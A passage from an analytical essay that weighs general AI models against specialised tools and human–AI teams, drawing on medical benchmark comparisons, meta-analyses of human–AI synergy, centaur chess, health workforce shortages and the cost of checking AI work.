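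The theorem also applies to specialists. A model specialised in proteins would do no better than chance on average across every conceivable way of matching chemical sequences to shapes. It succeeds because real proteins obey the laws of physics, which rule out most of these. The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't show that the assumptions have to be narrow. For example, the assumption that similar causes have similar effects is useful for proteins and traffic, and probably for tax law too.

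Goldfeder and colleagues are more convincing when they criticise definitions of AGI that require it to do anything computable. A system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have none for each. But most definitions require only the range of work that people do, and those tasks overlap heavily. A model that has learned arithmetic can use it in both accountancy and nursing.

Their better argument is about *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes a model worse at another. Training adjusts the same parameters for every task, so if a legal example pushes a parameter up and a chemistry example pushes it down, the model may end up bad at both subjects. Many large models reduce the problem by using different subsets of their parameters for different kinds of input. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works.

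They are right, but the specialisation happens inside a single model that a company trains as a whole and users treat as a general system. Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about proteins and laundry makes an exception for a system that recovers specialisation internally. Given that exception, we can't tell from theory which kind of system will do better at a given task, so both have to be tested.

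### Head-to-head tests in medicine

The most direct comparisons come from medicine, and their results conflict. Most involve OpenEvidence, a service that answers doctors' questions. About two-thirds of US physicians use it, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models scored higher on a set of 1,000 test items. Newer general models won again in the version *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, and also did better on 100 real questions from physicians. On HealthBench, which compares answers with expert clinical judgement, GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and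 neither specialised tool reached 63 (Okoone, *General-purpose large language models outperformed specialized clinical AI tools*).

In June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence at work. In blind comparisons, 149 practising physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialty. The paper reports each system's *win difference*, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. OpenEvidence ranked first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

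| System | HealthBench score out of 100, from Vishwanath and colleagues | Win difference on accuracy, from Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general model | 88 (GPT-5.2) | −21.1 points (GPT-5.5) |
| Google's general model | 79.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −2.1 points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic's general model | 77 (Claude Opus 4.6) | −1.5 points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6 | +24.7 points |
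| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3 | not included |

Both studies have weaknesses that favour the winner. EMARKETER points out that general models learn from public data that includes medical exams, and that OpenAI created HealthBench, on which its own model came top. UpToDate's owners complained to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study. The researchers had released their scoring rules and some sample questions but, Spichak reports, not the full set. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's reviewers said the first draft had "fundamental flaws".

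In the other study, OpenEvidence supplied the questions and emailed the surveys to physicians, under a plan it had agreed with the researchers. The questions came from its own users, so they were the kind it was designed to answer. About half of the judges had OpenEvidence accounts and may have recognised its style. When Feng and colleagues checked for these problems, OpenEvidence still won among physicians without accounts, though by less, and it led by 14.1 points in accuracy on questions taken from HealthBench.

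Its lead is also smaller than the table suggests. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and saw no difference the other 40.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so it may have lost partly for that reason. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

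The scoring method probably matters too. HealthBench scores an answer against a list of points written in advance, whereas Feng and colleagues asked specialists which of two answers they preferred. A doctor with a patient waiting may care most about a clear recommendation with a trustworthy source, and OpenEvidence's biggest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources. The specialists' preferences seem the better guide for that kind of use, although they can't show which system leads to healthier patients. All the general models in both studies are older than Astra.

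The two clinical tools in these studies are specialised in a different sense from Deep Blue, or from MYCIN with its hand-written rules. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes both tools as based on large language models. The studies therefore compare general models with products that add medical engineering to a language model, and Feng and colleagues credit OpenEvidence's success to that engineering.

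Another way to specialise a model is to train it further on medical text, but the results are mixed. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) finds no conclusive evidence that models trained this way consistently beat general ones in everyday practice. *HIVMedQA* (2025), which tested models on questions about treating HIV, suggests a reason. Medical training texts are mostly formal and academic, so a model trained heavily on them can become worse at ordinary conversation and at ambiguous cases, such as a patient who says "I've been a bit off since the new tablets".

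### Law and mathematics

A Stanford University study published in 2025 tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Their answers were false, or cited sources that didn't support them, between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4. But the specialised tools could search the companies' legal databases, while GPT-4 had to answer from memory. The comparison therefore mostly shows the value of access to the right documents, which a general model can have too. GPT-4 is also now several generations old.

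In mathematics, the evidence has shifted towards general models. Belova and colleagues cite AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's system for geometry problems, as a success for specialisation. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its successor AlphaGeometry 2 and another specialised system, AlphaProof, together scored 28 points out of 42. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the problems change each year. Google had also given Gemini extra training in mathematics.

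AlphaGeometry 2, the specialised system, was still far faster at geometry. It solved the geometry problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad in 19 seconds once it had a formal version. Anyone who only needed geometry would want that program, but a contestant also needs algebra and number theory. General models have since solved problems that had been open for decades.

A general system can use a specialised one. A model that can run other programs could send a geometry question to AlphaGeometry or download a chess program. This adds to the general system's abilities and lets people use the specialised tool even if they don't know that it exists or how to write a problem in its formal language.

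### Making specialists for a society of models

Belova and colleagues take this division of labour further by proposing a "society" in which a small coordinating model passes questions to specialists. They accept that fine-tuning on medical text isn't enough to make a good specialist, because a model can pick up a field's vocabulary without learning to reason in it. Their remedy is the *knowledge graph*, a network of facts that each link two things, such as "drug A blocks enzyme B" and "enzyme B breaks down drug C".

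A program can generate questions by following the links. From those two facts, it can generate a question about what happens to the level of drug C when a patient also takes drug A. Nobody has to write the answer, because the path through the graph shows that the level of drug C will probably rise. The trainers can then reward a model for correct intermediate steps as well as for the correct conclusion.

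Belova and colleagues report two results from this method, both by members of the same Princeton group. A 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on about 24,000 such tasks, beat larger general models on 3,675 medical questions. A 14-billion-parameter model, trained only on questions that joined up to three facts, could answer questions that joined four or five, and it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest of them. This is impressive for models of that size, but they were tested on exactly the skill they were trained in, and the group designed the 3,675-question test itself. Doctors' real questions are harder because they often leave out facts or include irrelevant ones.

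If the method works in other fields, it would lower the cost of building a separate system (*S* in the break-even formula) and so make it more economical to have many. Medicine is a favourable place to start, because researchers have already organised a great deal of medical knowledge into graphs. For other fields, the group has built a program called GraphMERT that extracts the facts from text. It needs a small graph from the field to start from, and a separate language model still has to tidy up its output. It would probably work poorly in a field such as social work, where much of the knowledge isn't written down as facts of this kind.

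Belova and colleagues also recognise that good specialists don't automatically make a good team. Models that only send each other messages may misunderstand one another, repeat work or rely on conflicting assumptions. The group therefore wants rules for how the coordinating model divides a question, how the specialists settle disagreements, and how a final stage checks the answer before the user sees it. A doctor treating someone with diabetes, kidney disease and a heart condition faces the same problem with human specialists, each of whom may recommend a drug that another would rule out. The group's reported results come from single medical models, so nobody yet knows whether its society would handle that patient better than one general model would.

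## How well people and machines work together

The claim that specialised tools and people are enough together depends on people choosing the right tool, doing what it can't and catching its mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person does better with the AI than without it. Researchers have run fewer experiments to test whether the AI does better with a person than alone.

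### What a team has to beat

Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of the tumours in a set of scans, a program finds 90%, and the radiologist using the program finds 85%. The team beats the radiologist, but the program alone would find more tumours. Researchers call it *human augmentation* when a team beats the person alone, and *human–AI synergy* when it beats both the person alone and the AI alone.

Synergy matters more for the sceptic's argument. If people usually improve a good machine's results, even a very capable general system would work better with a person, and a person with good tools might keep up with it. Otherwise, a person with tools will fall behind once a general system is better than both the person and the tools.

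### The 2024 meta-analysis

The best-known evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They found 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and pooled the results. Some experiments tested several conditions, so there were 370 results in all.

They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), corrected slightly for small samples. On an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a gap of about five points.

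The teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, or about six points on that exam. They scored 0.23 lower, or about two points, than whichever did better alone, the people or the machines. The 95% confidence interval for this loss runs from 0.07 to 0.39, so the loss is small but probably real. The gain over people may be overestimated, because there were signs that journals had published favourable results more often.

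The result depended a lot on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. When the person was better, the team did better than the person alone by 0.46. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When people from the same pool identified birds, with the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI, they were right 81% of the time alone and the team was right 90% of the time.

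Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so someone who judged the machine's advice poorly could reject it when it was right. This hypothesis fits both the bird and review results.

The type of task mattered too. Teams lost 0.27 on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, but with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This may be because creative work mixes ideas with routine filling in, so the person and the machine can each do part of it. With decisions, each usually did the whole task and the person then picked an answer.

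These experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the AI in them resembled classifiers, programs that sort things into categories such as "genuine" and "fake". The experiments are therefore poor evidence about current general models, but good evidence about the sceptic's combination of people and specialised tools.

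The sceptic can accept the result about hotel reviews and let the program judge the reviews without a person. This is consistent with the sufficiency argument as long as a specialised program exists for the task. The argument is weaker for tasks that people do because nobody has built a specialised program for them. If a general system becomes better than people at those tasks, the 2024 results suggest that giving people a tool will often not make up the difference.

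### The same test with generative AI

In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up on generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the experiments, read them and extract the numbers. The agents included 420 papers with 1,955 results, and almost none of the experiments had been in the earlier analysis.

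People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure looks worse than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that teamwork has deteriorated. It also rests on only 171 results, because more than nine in ten compared the team with the person but not with the AI alone, which leaves a reader unable to tell whether the person was helping.

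Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways too. Their AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to tell whether doing so helped.

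### Doctors and programmers

It is easier to see what happens inside a team in individual trials than in averages over hundreds of experiments. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use a language model. The model barely helped the doctors, but on its own it did much better than they did.

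Some researchers blamed the way the doctors had used it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The doctor and the model each assessed the case, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Seventy American doctors took part. Some saw the model's opinion first, and others had to commit to their own answer before seeing it.

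In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases. They randomly assigned 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to work with or without its suggestions. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 computer science students and recent graduates on four programming tasks each, two with an AI assistant and two without. They had up to an hour per task. The tasks included vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation.

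| Study | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial of 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 16 points above people alone |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 18.9% | 31.1% | 0.7% |

Everett and colleagues give two figures for the AI alone, 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. By either figure, it was not reliably better than the doctors who worked with it. In the kidney trial, the AI alone was clearly better than the doctors who worked with it. In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of them. Bad advice did little harm, since only one of 69 answers that had been right became wrong.

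The programming study is the only one in the table that found synergy, and its design made that likely. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if the AI models they tested almost always failed it. The study does show that people can supply something AI lacks, in this case an understanding of what a vague request means. But the models date from July 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect better ones to solve some of the tasks alone. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so they can probably do some of these tasks alone already.

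AI doesn't always help, even by the easier standard. *IACDM* (2026) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, but the error shows that a team's work can seem to be going better than it is. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites research on 4,867 developers who completed 26% more tasks with AI, with the biggest gains among junior staff.

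### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting is a useful test because neither people nor machines can look up the answers. Metaculus, a company that runs forecasting tournaments, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

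In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they led by 1.25 points on 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead then fell to 0.26 points, which luck could easily explain. Professionals still took the top four places when everyone was ranked separately. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the September Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to the public that no AI had won before.

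Others disagree about how close AI models are to matching superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its conclusion on the institute's own set of questions. In response, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. The sample is small, as *Not So Fast* acknowledges, and the company sells superforecasters' predictions.

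The Metaculus comparisons had no mixed team of people and bots, so they can't show whether one would have won. The human team may have used AI, though. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and add to their analysis. If the professionals did that, the near tie was between people with AI and AI alone, and the people added very little on average.

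*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) had people and language models predict which new ventures would do best. The best model's ranking matched the real outcomes more closely than a ranking that combined it with the best human expert's. The model and the expert made their predictions independently, so the test doesn't show whether they would have done better by discussing the ventures.

### What happened in chess

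Chess has the longest record of people and strong machines working together. In 1998, the year after losing to Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov organised a match in León, Spain, in which both players could consult a chess program. According to *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, Kasparov had previously beaten his opponent, Veselin Topalov, 4–0, but this match ended 3–3 because the computers cancelled out his advantage in tactics. People called this form of the game advanced chess, or centaur chess, after the creature that is half human and half horse.

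In 2005 an online chess tournament let teams use any help they liked. Two amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer working alone. The amateurs' method mattered because the programs of the time had weaknesses. *The Rise and Fall* explains that a good player could make a program look more deeply at a promising line, or guide it through an endgame that needed a long plan. A person could also choose between programs when they disagreed.

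*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* counts eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. As the programs improved, the players contributed less, until it no longer made sense for a person to intervene. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that choosing between programs has become worthwhile again, because the best ones now work on quite different principles, but that another program makes the choice.

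Some people expect other work to go the same way. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful team of person and machine will last more than ten years, because people will soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that in chess, unlike in most human activities, the options are fixed and the players can see the whole position. Gwern replied that Kasparov and others had used chess to argue that such teams had a future.

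That is a fair answer to them, but it doesn't support a ten-year limit for nursing or teaching. A chess program has all the information that matters to the result. A teacher may know that a pupil's parents have just separated, and no program will take that into account unless somebody gives it that information.

### What the experiments leave out

The medical trials gave everybody a complete written case. Somebody else had already questioned the patient, ordered the tests and decided which facts were worth mentioning. The 1979 test of MYCIN had the same limitation. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that real clinical information is scattered and noisy, so their result can't show whether a hospital could replace its doctors. People may add much more to a team when part of the job is to find out what the problem is.

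Accuracy can also be a poor measure of what an organisation wants. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of bakery staff who used AI forecasts of the next day's sales. The most accurate forecasts did not produce the best business results, and people had to balance them against other aims. For example, a shop may prefer throwing away a few loaves to turning away a regular customer.

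In some jobs a person has to be responsible, however accurate the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that human augmentation is the right measure when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They add that including a person can be worthwhile if it prevents a few very serious errors, even if it lowers the average score. The person's approval takes time, though. A team that is no more accurate than the AI alone may still be the cheapest option if the AI does only part of the work.

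Most experiments are also short. In the programming study, each task lasted at most an hour, whereas a software project can run for years and require someone to remember why the team made a decision eighteen months earlier. Over a long project, people could get better at judging the AI's advice, or they could lose skills by relying on it. The 2026 meta-analysis doesn't establish effects on learning or the retention of skills.

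### Whether better methods can restore the gain

If the problem is that people ignore good advice, better interfaces and training might fix it, and there is some evidence for both. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* finds that the format of a model's advice strongly affects radiology diagnoses. Doctors with advice did better overall than doctors without it, but neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses reliably helped. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country where doctors who had taken a course on using AI scored 71.4% with its help, against 42.6% for doctors without it.

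Both results are gains over doctors alone. Doctors can match the AI by accepting more of its good advice, but to outperform it they must also recognise some of its mistakes and correct them. The collaborative version of GPT-4 fits this, since it helped doctors a lot but did not raise their scores above the model's own.

People's abilities may matter as much as the interface. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with 26 three-person teams. Only 14 teams used AI, spread across four models, so the experiment is weak evidence that the choice of model doesn't matter.

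Another remedy is to divide the cases so that both partners don't judge every one. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI beat 78% of them on one measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average performance because they gave its advice too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to doctors, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. This kind of divided work did well in the 2026 meta-analysis. However, doctors would no longer check the cases the AI handled, so its confidence must be low when it is likely to be wrong.

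### When partners make different mistakes

Even a weak partner can help a strong one if their mistakes differ. Suppose a model's forecasts typically miss by *a* points and a person's by *b*, neither has a consistent bias, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The average of the two forecasts then typically misses by

√(*a*² + *b*² + 2*rab*) / 2.

A model's estimates might typically miss by 10 and a person's by 15. If their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the average of the two estimates misses by about 9, so the person improves the result despite being less accurate than the model. If *r* is 0.5, the average misses by about 10.9, which is worse than using the model alone.

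A simple average gives the person's forecast too much weight in that case. Giving it one-seventh of the weight cuts the error to about 9.8, slightly better than the model alone. In general, the person's forecast deserves some weight whenever *r* is less than *a*/*b*. So as the model improves, the person's forecast helps only if its errors are less and less like the model's, and the gain shrinks. If the model missed by only 5 and the errors were unrelated, the best possible mixture would still miss by about 4.7. The gain from adding a person probably shrank in a similar way in chess as programs improved.

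*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports the same effect in practice: a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that duplicates what the group already has. The best evidence for mixed groups comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* analysed more than 2,000 written cases and found that groups of doctors and language models diagnosed more accurately than individual doctors, single models, groups of doctors alone, or groups of models alone.

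Working closely together can remove this advantage. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but judging by the transcripts, that answer seems to have influenced it anyway. A model that leans towards the doctor's opinion will tend to repeat the doctor's mistakes. A hospital that wants two different opinions should therefore collect them separately before comparing them.

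People and machines are most likely to make different mistakes when they have different information. A doctor examining a patient may notice a tremor that nobody wrote down, while a model given 50 earlier test results may detect a slow decline that the doctor missed. The doctor would lose this advantage once the model could examine the patient too.

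## What human and machine labour cost

People can make up for the limits of specialised software only where an employer can find someone who has the right training, lives in the right place, isn't already busy and will work for what the employer can pay. A hospital that has no doctor, for example, can't pair one with a model. The sufficiency argument assumes that such people are available, since it relies on the world's eight billion people to do whatever specialised software can't. But the size of the world's population is a poor guide to how many people meet an employer's needs.

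### Too few health workers

Health care is a good example because governments count its workers. There are more than 70 million, according to News' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) still projects a shortage of 11.1 million by 2030, and expects 67 countries to have too few staff for their populations' needs. Nearly a quarter of doctors are over 55 and likely to retire within a decade.

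The size of the health worker shortage depends on the level of coverage used to measure it. ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026) reports researchers' finding that the world has over 34 million too few doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists for a moderate level of universal health coverage, even though the number of health workers has nearly tripled since 1990.

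Countries can't close a gap like this quickly, because someone who starts medical school in 2027 probably won't be a fully trained surgeon until around 2040. An excellent surgeon can pass on her skill only slowly and to a few students at a time, and she treats fewer patients while she teaches.

Health workers are also unevenly spread. Europe has 13 times as many doctors per person as Africa, and six times as many nurses and midwives. A doctor's spare time in Vienna is little use to a clinic in Malawi. Migration may widen the gap, since nearly 46% of health workers in WHO's African region say they intend to move abroad, according to WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026).

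The same WHO report also supports the sceptic's reply that part of the shortage is a lack of money to hire workers who are already trained. The region has only 46% of the health workers it needs, yet about 943,000 trained health workers there had no job in 2024. WHO estimates that countries could close the gap by spending about $4 more per person per year, which is cheap by most standards. But money alone wouldn't be enough, because hiring all the unemployed health workers would fill at most about a sixth of the 5.85 million posts WHO expects the region to be short of in 2030.

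Staff counts also overstate how much skilled help patients get. WHO reports that health workers in the region diagnose about 62% of cases correctly and give the right treatment in 40% of those, so only about a quarter of patients get both. Better advice could help the other three-quarters, and it could come from a general model, a specialised one or a better-trained colleague. But advice cannot replace the staff needed to deliver babies and change dressings. The figures are therefore strong evidence of a shortage of skilled people, but weaker evidence that AGI would end it.

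### Copying a worker

A trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run many copies at once, each with all the skills of the original. If a model learns to read chest X-rays this week, a thousand clinics could be using it next week, whereas a thousand new radiologists would each have to go through the whole training.

Specialised software shares the advantage of copying that software has over people. Thousands of laboratories can use AlphaFold at once. Copying gives general systems an advantage only in work that no specialised program does, where the only alternative is people.

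Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated how many tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) OpenAI's models could process in a day. To convert this into a number of workers, they divided it by the number of tokens a person gets through in a working day of reading, thinking and writing. With invented figures, if a person gets through 100,000 tokens a day, a company that can process 700 billion a day has the equivalent of 7 million workers.

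One estimate of how many AI workers OpenAI could deploy gives 7 million in its calculation but tens of millions in its summary. Both numbers apply only to the narrow set of tasks that 2025 models could do. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the chips companies are installing could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

A company can run only as many copies of an AI as its chips and electricity allow. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect economic growth, assumes that developers must divide their computing power between training better models and running more copies of the ones they have. A company that uses all its chips to serve customers this year will have a worse model next year than if it had used some of them for training.

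A few good workers may also be worth more than a million copies of a mediocre one. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

### What the same work costs

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, at least 90% less. On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88% less time.

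The gap was smaller in computer security. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) studied penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. One version of an AI agent cost $18.21 an hour and another cost $59. The average American tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour over a 2,080-hour year, so the more expensive agent cost almost as much per hour as the tester's salary. Other employer costs, such as insurance and pensions, add about 45% to American wages on average, which would raise the tester's cost to about $87 an hour.

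These prices go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a yearly fall by a factor of about five to ten for a given level of performance, and cites other estimates from about three to 1,000, depending on the test.

But people who want the best results usually buy the newest model, which can be expensive. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports costs from about $0.04 per task for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored highest but fully solved only 3% of the tasks, which works out at more than $1,000 per complete solution. Counting only complete solutions is too harsh, since a partly correct report can still save somebody time, but it shows how misleading the price per attempt can be.

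### Adding the cost of checking and mistakes

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which judges compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

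A client who uses an agent therefore has to pay someone to check the work, and sometimes to do it again. Let *h* be the cost of having a person do the task, *c* the cost of an AI attempt, *v* the cost of checking it, and *p* the chance that the attempt is good enough. If the checker catches every bad attempt and a person then redoes the task, the average cost is

*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

This is less than *h* only if *c* + *v* is less than *p* × *h*.

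Suppose a task costs $24.79 with a person and $2.39 with an agent. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, using it saves money as long as checking costs less than $17.44, or about 21 minutes of work at $50 an hour. If it succeeds 15.8% of the time, as Fable 5 did on the freelance projects, checking has to cost less than $1.53, or under two minutes of work. This is only an illustration, because the prices and the success rate come from different sets of tasks, but it shows that the cost of checking work and redoing failures can cancel out a 90% discount.

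Checkers also miss errors. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much of a job to give to AI and how carefully to check the result. A quick check catches the obvious errors, but finding the rest may mean redoing the calculation or asking an expert, which raises the cost. In this model, only a worker's skill at doing the task mattered before AI, but now skill at checking matters too. Better models don't always make checking easier. The Decoder reports that stronger models make less noticeable mistakes, meeting the obvious requirements but missing details that only a careful reader would find.

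Suppose an agent gets 5% of contracts wrong, the checker misses one in five of those, and each missed mistake costs $10,000. Mistakes then cost an average of $100 per contract, far more than the $22 saved by using the agent. But a lawyer who gets one contract in 100 wrong, with nobody checking, also costs the client an average of $100 per contract in mistakes, so a fair comparison has to count the mistakes that get through in both cases.

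*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that more computing power can keep making work cheaper to produce, but that the scarce time of experienced people limits how much of it anyone can check. Checking is especially expensive when a mistake takes years to show up, as it might in a pension plan.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and agents, and adds up salaries, the cost of running the agents and the cost of bugs that reach customers. In most scenarios the cheapest team still spent more on people than on agents. With the most capable cheap agents, that team's developers spent about 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. Mixed teams could also work at speeds that no team of people could reach, though at the highest speeds they had to rely heavily on agents. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how many bugs people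 and agents make and catch, but they support the sceptic's view that people and tools work best together, at least at ordinary speeds.

### Why a firm might automate only part of a task

The best economic argument for combining people with AI is Li and colleagues' finding that near-perfect accuracy often costs more than it saves. They studied computer vision, AI that interprets images, starting with 420 tasks from O\*NET that depend on sight, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals. To find out how accurate an AI would need to be, they surveyed 3,778 people who knew one of the jobs, averaging about ten answers per task. Respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes at the task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would be wrong. Li and colleagues call these people domain experts but recruited them through an online survey platform, so the answers are probably rough.

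The group then used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involved and how many possible answers each judgement had, and five researchers checked the estimates. For example, a truck driver's vehicle inspection involves about 20 yes-or-no judgements, such as whether there is enough oil. A zoologist may make only one judgement, but choose from hundreds of species. The group also trained a vision model in 80 ways, 50 times each, to see how its accuracy improved with more examples, longer training and a larger model.

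To turn accuracy into working time, they assumed a person's time on a task is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to remove. Suppose a photograph could show any of 512 equally likely species. Nine yes-or-no questions would identify the animal, because each can halve the number of possibilities. If an AI narrows the list to eight species, a person needs only three more questions, so the AI has saved two-thirds of the work without naming the animal.

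Savings grow more slowly as spending rises. For a judgement with two possible answers, Li and colleagues calculate that a small system would save 80.4% of the work, while one with four times as many training images and 100 times as much training computation would save 91.1%. With 500 possible answers, the savings would be 35.1% and 75.1%, so extra spending makes a bigger difference to hard tasks.

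They then worked out the cheapest choice for each task in each firm. If every firm had to build its own system, it would pay to automate work that earns only 10.8% of the wages paid for tasks computer vision could do. Partial automation makes up 8.4 points of that and full automation 2.4 points. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most are too small. A large airport might save millions by automating its luggage checks, but a two-person garage will never recover the cost of building a system that checks oil levels.

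But if all the firms in an industry group shared one service, it would pay to automate the work behind 96.7% of those wages. If the whole economy shared one, the figure would be 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation. Even then, the automated work would account for under 4% of all American pay, because most work isn't mainly visual.

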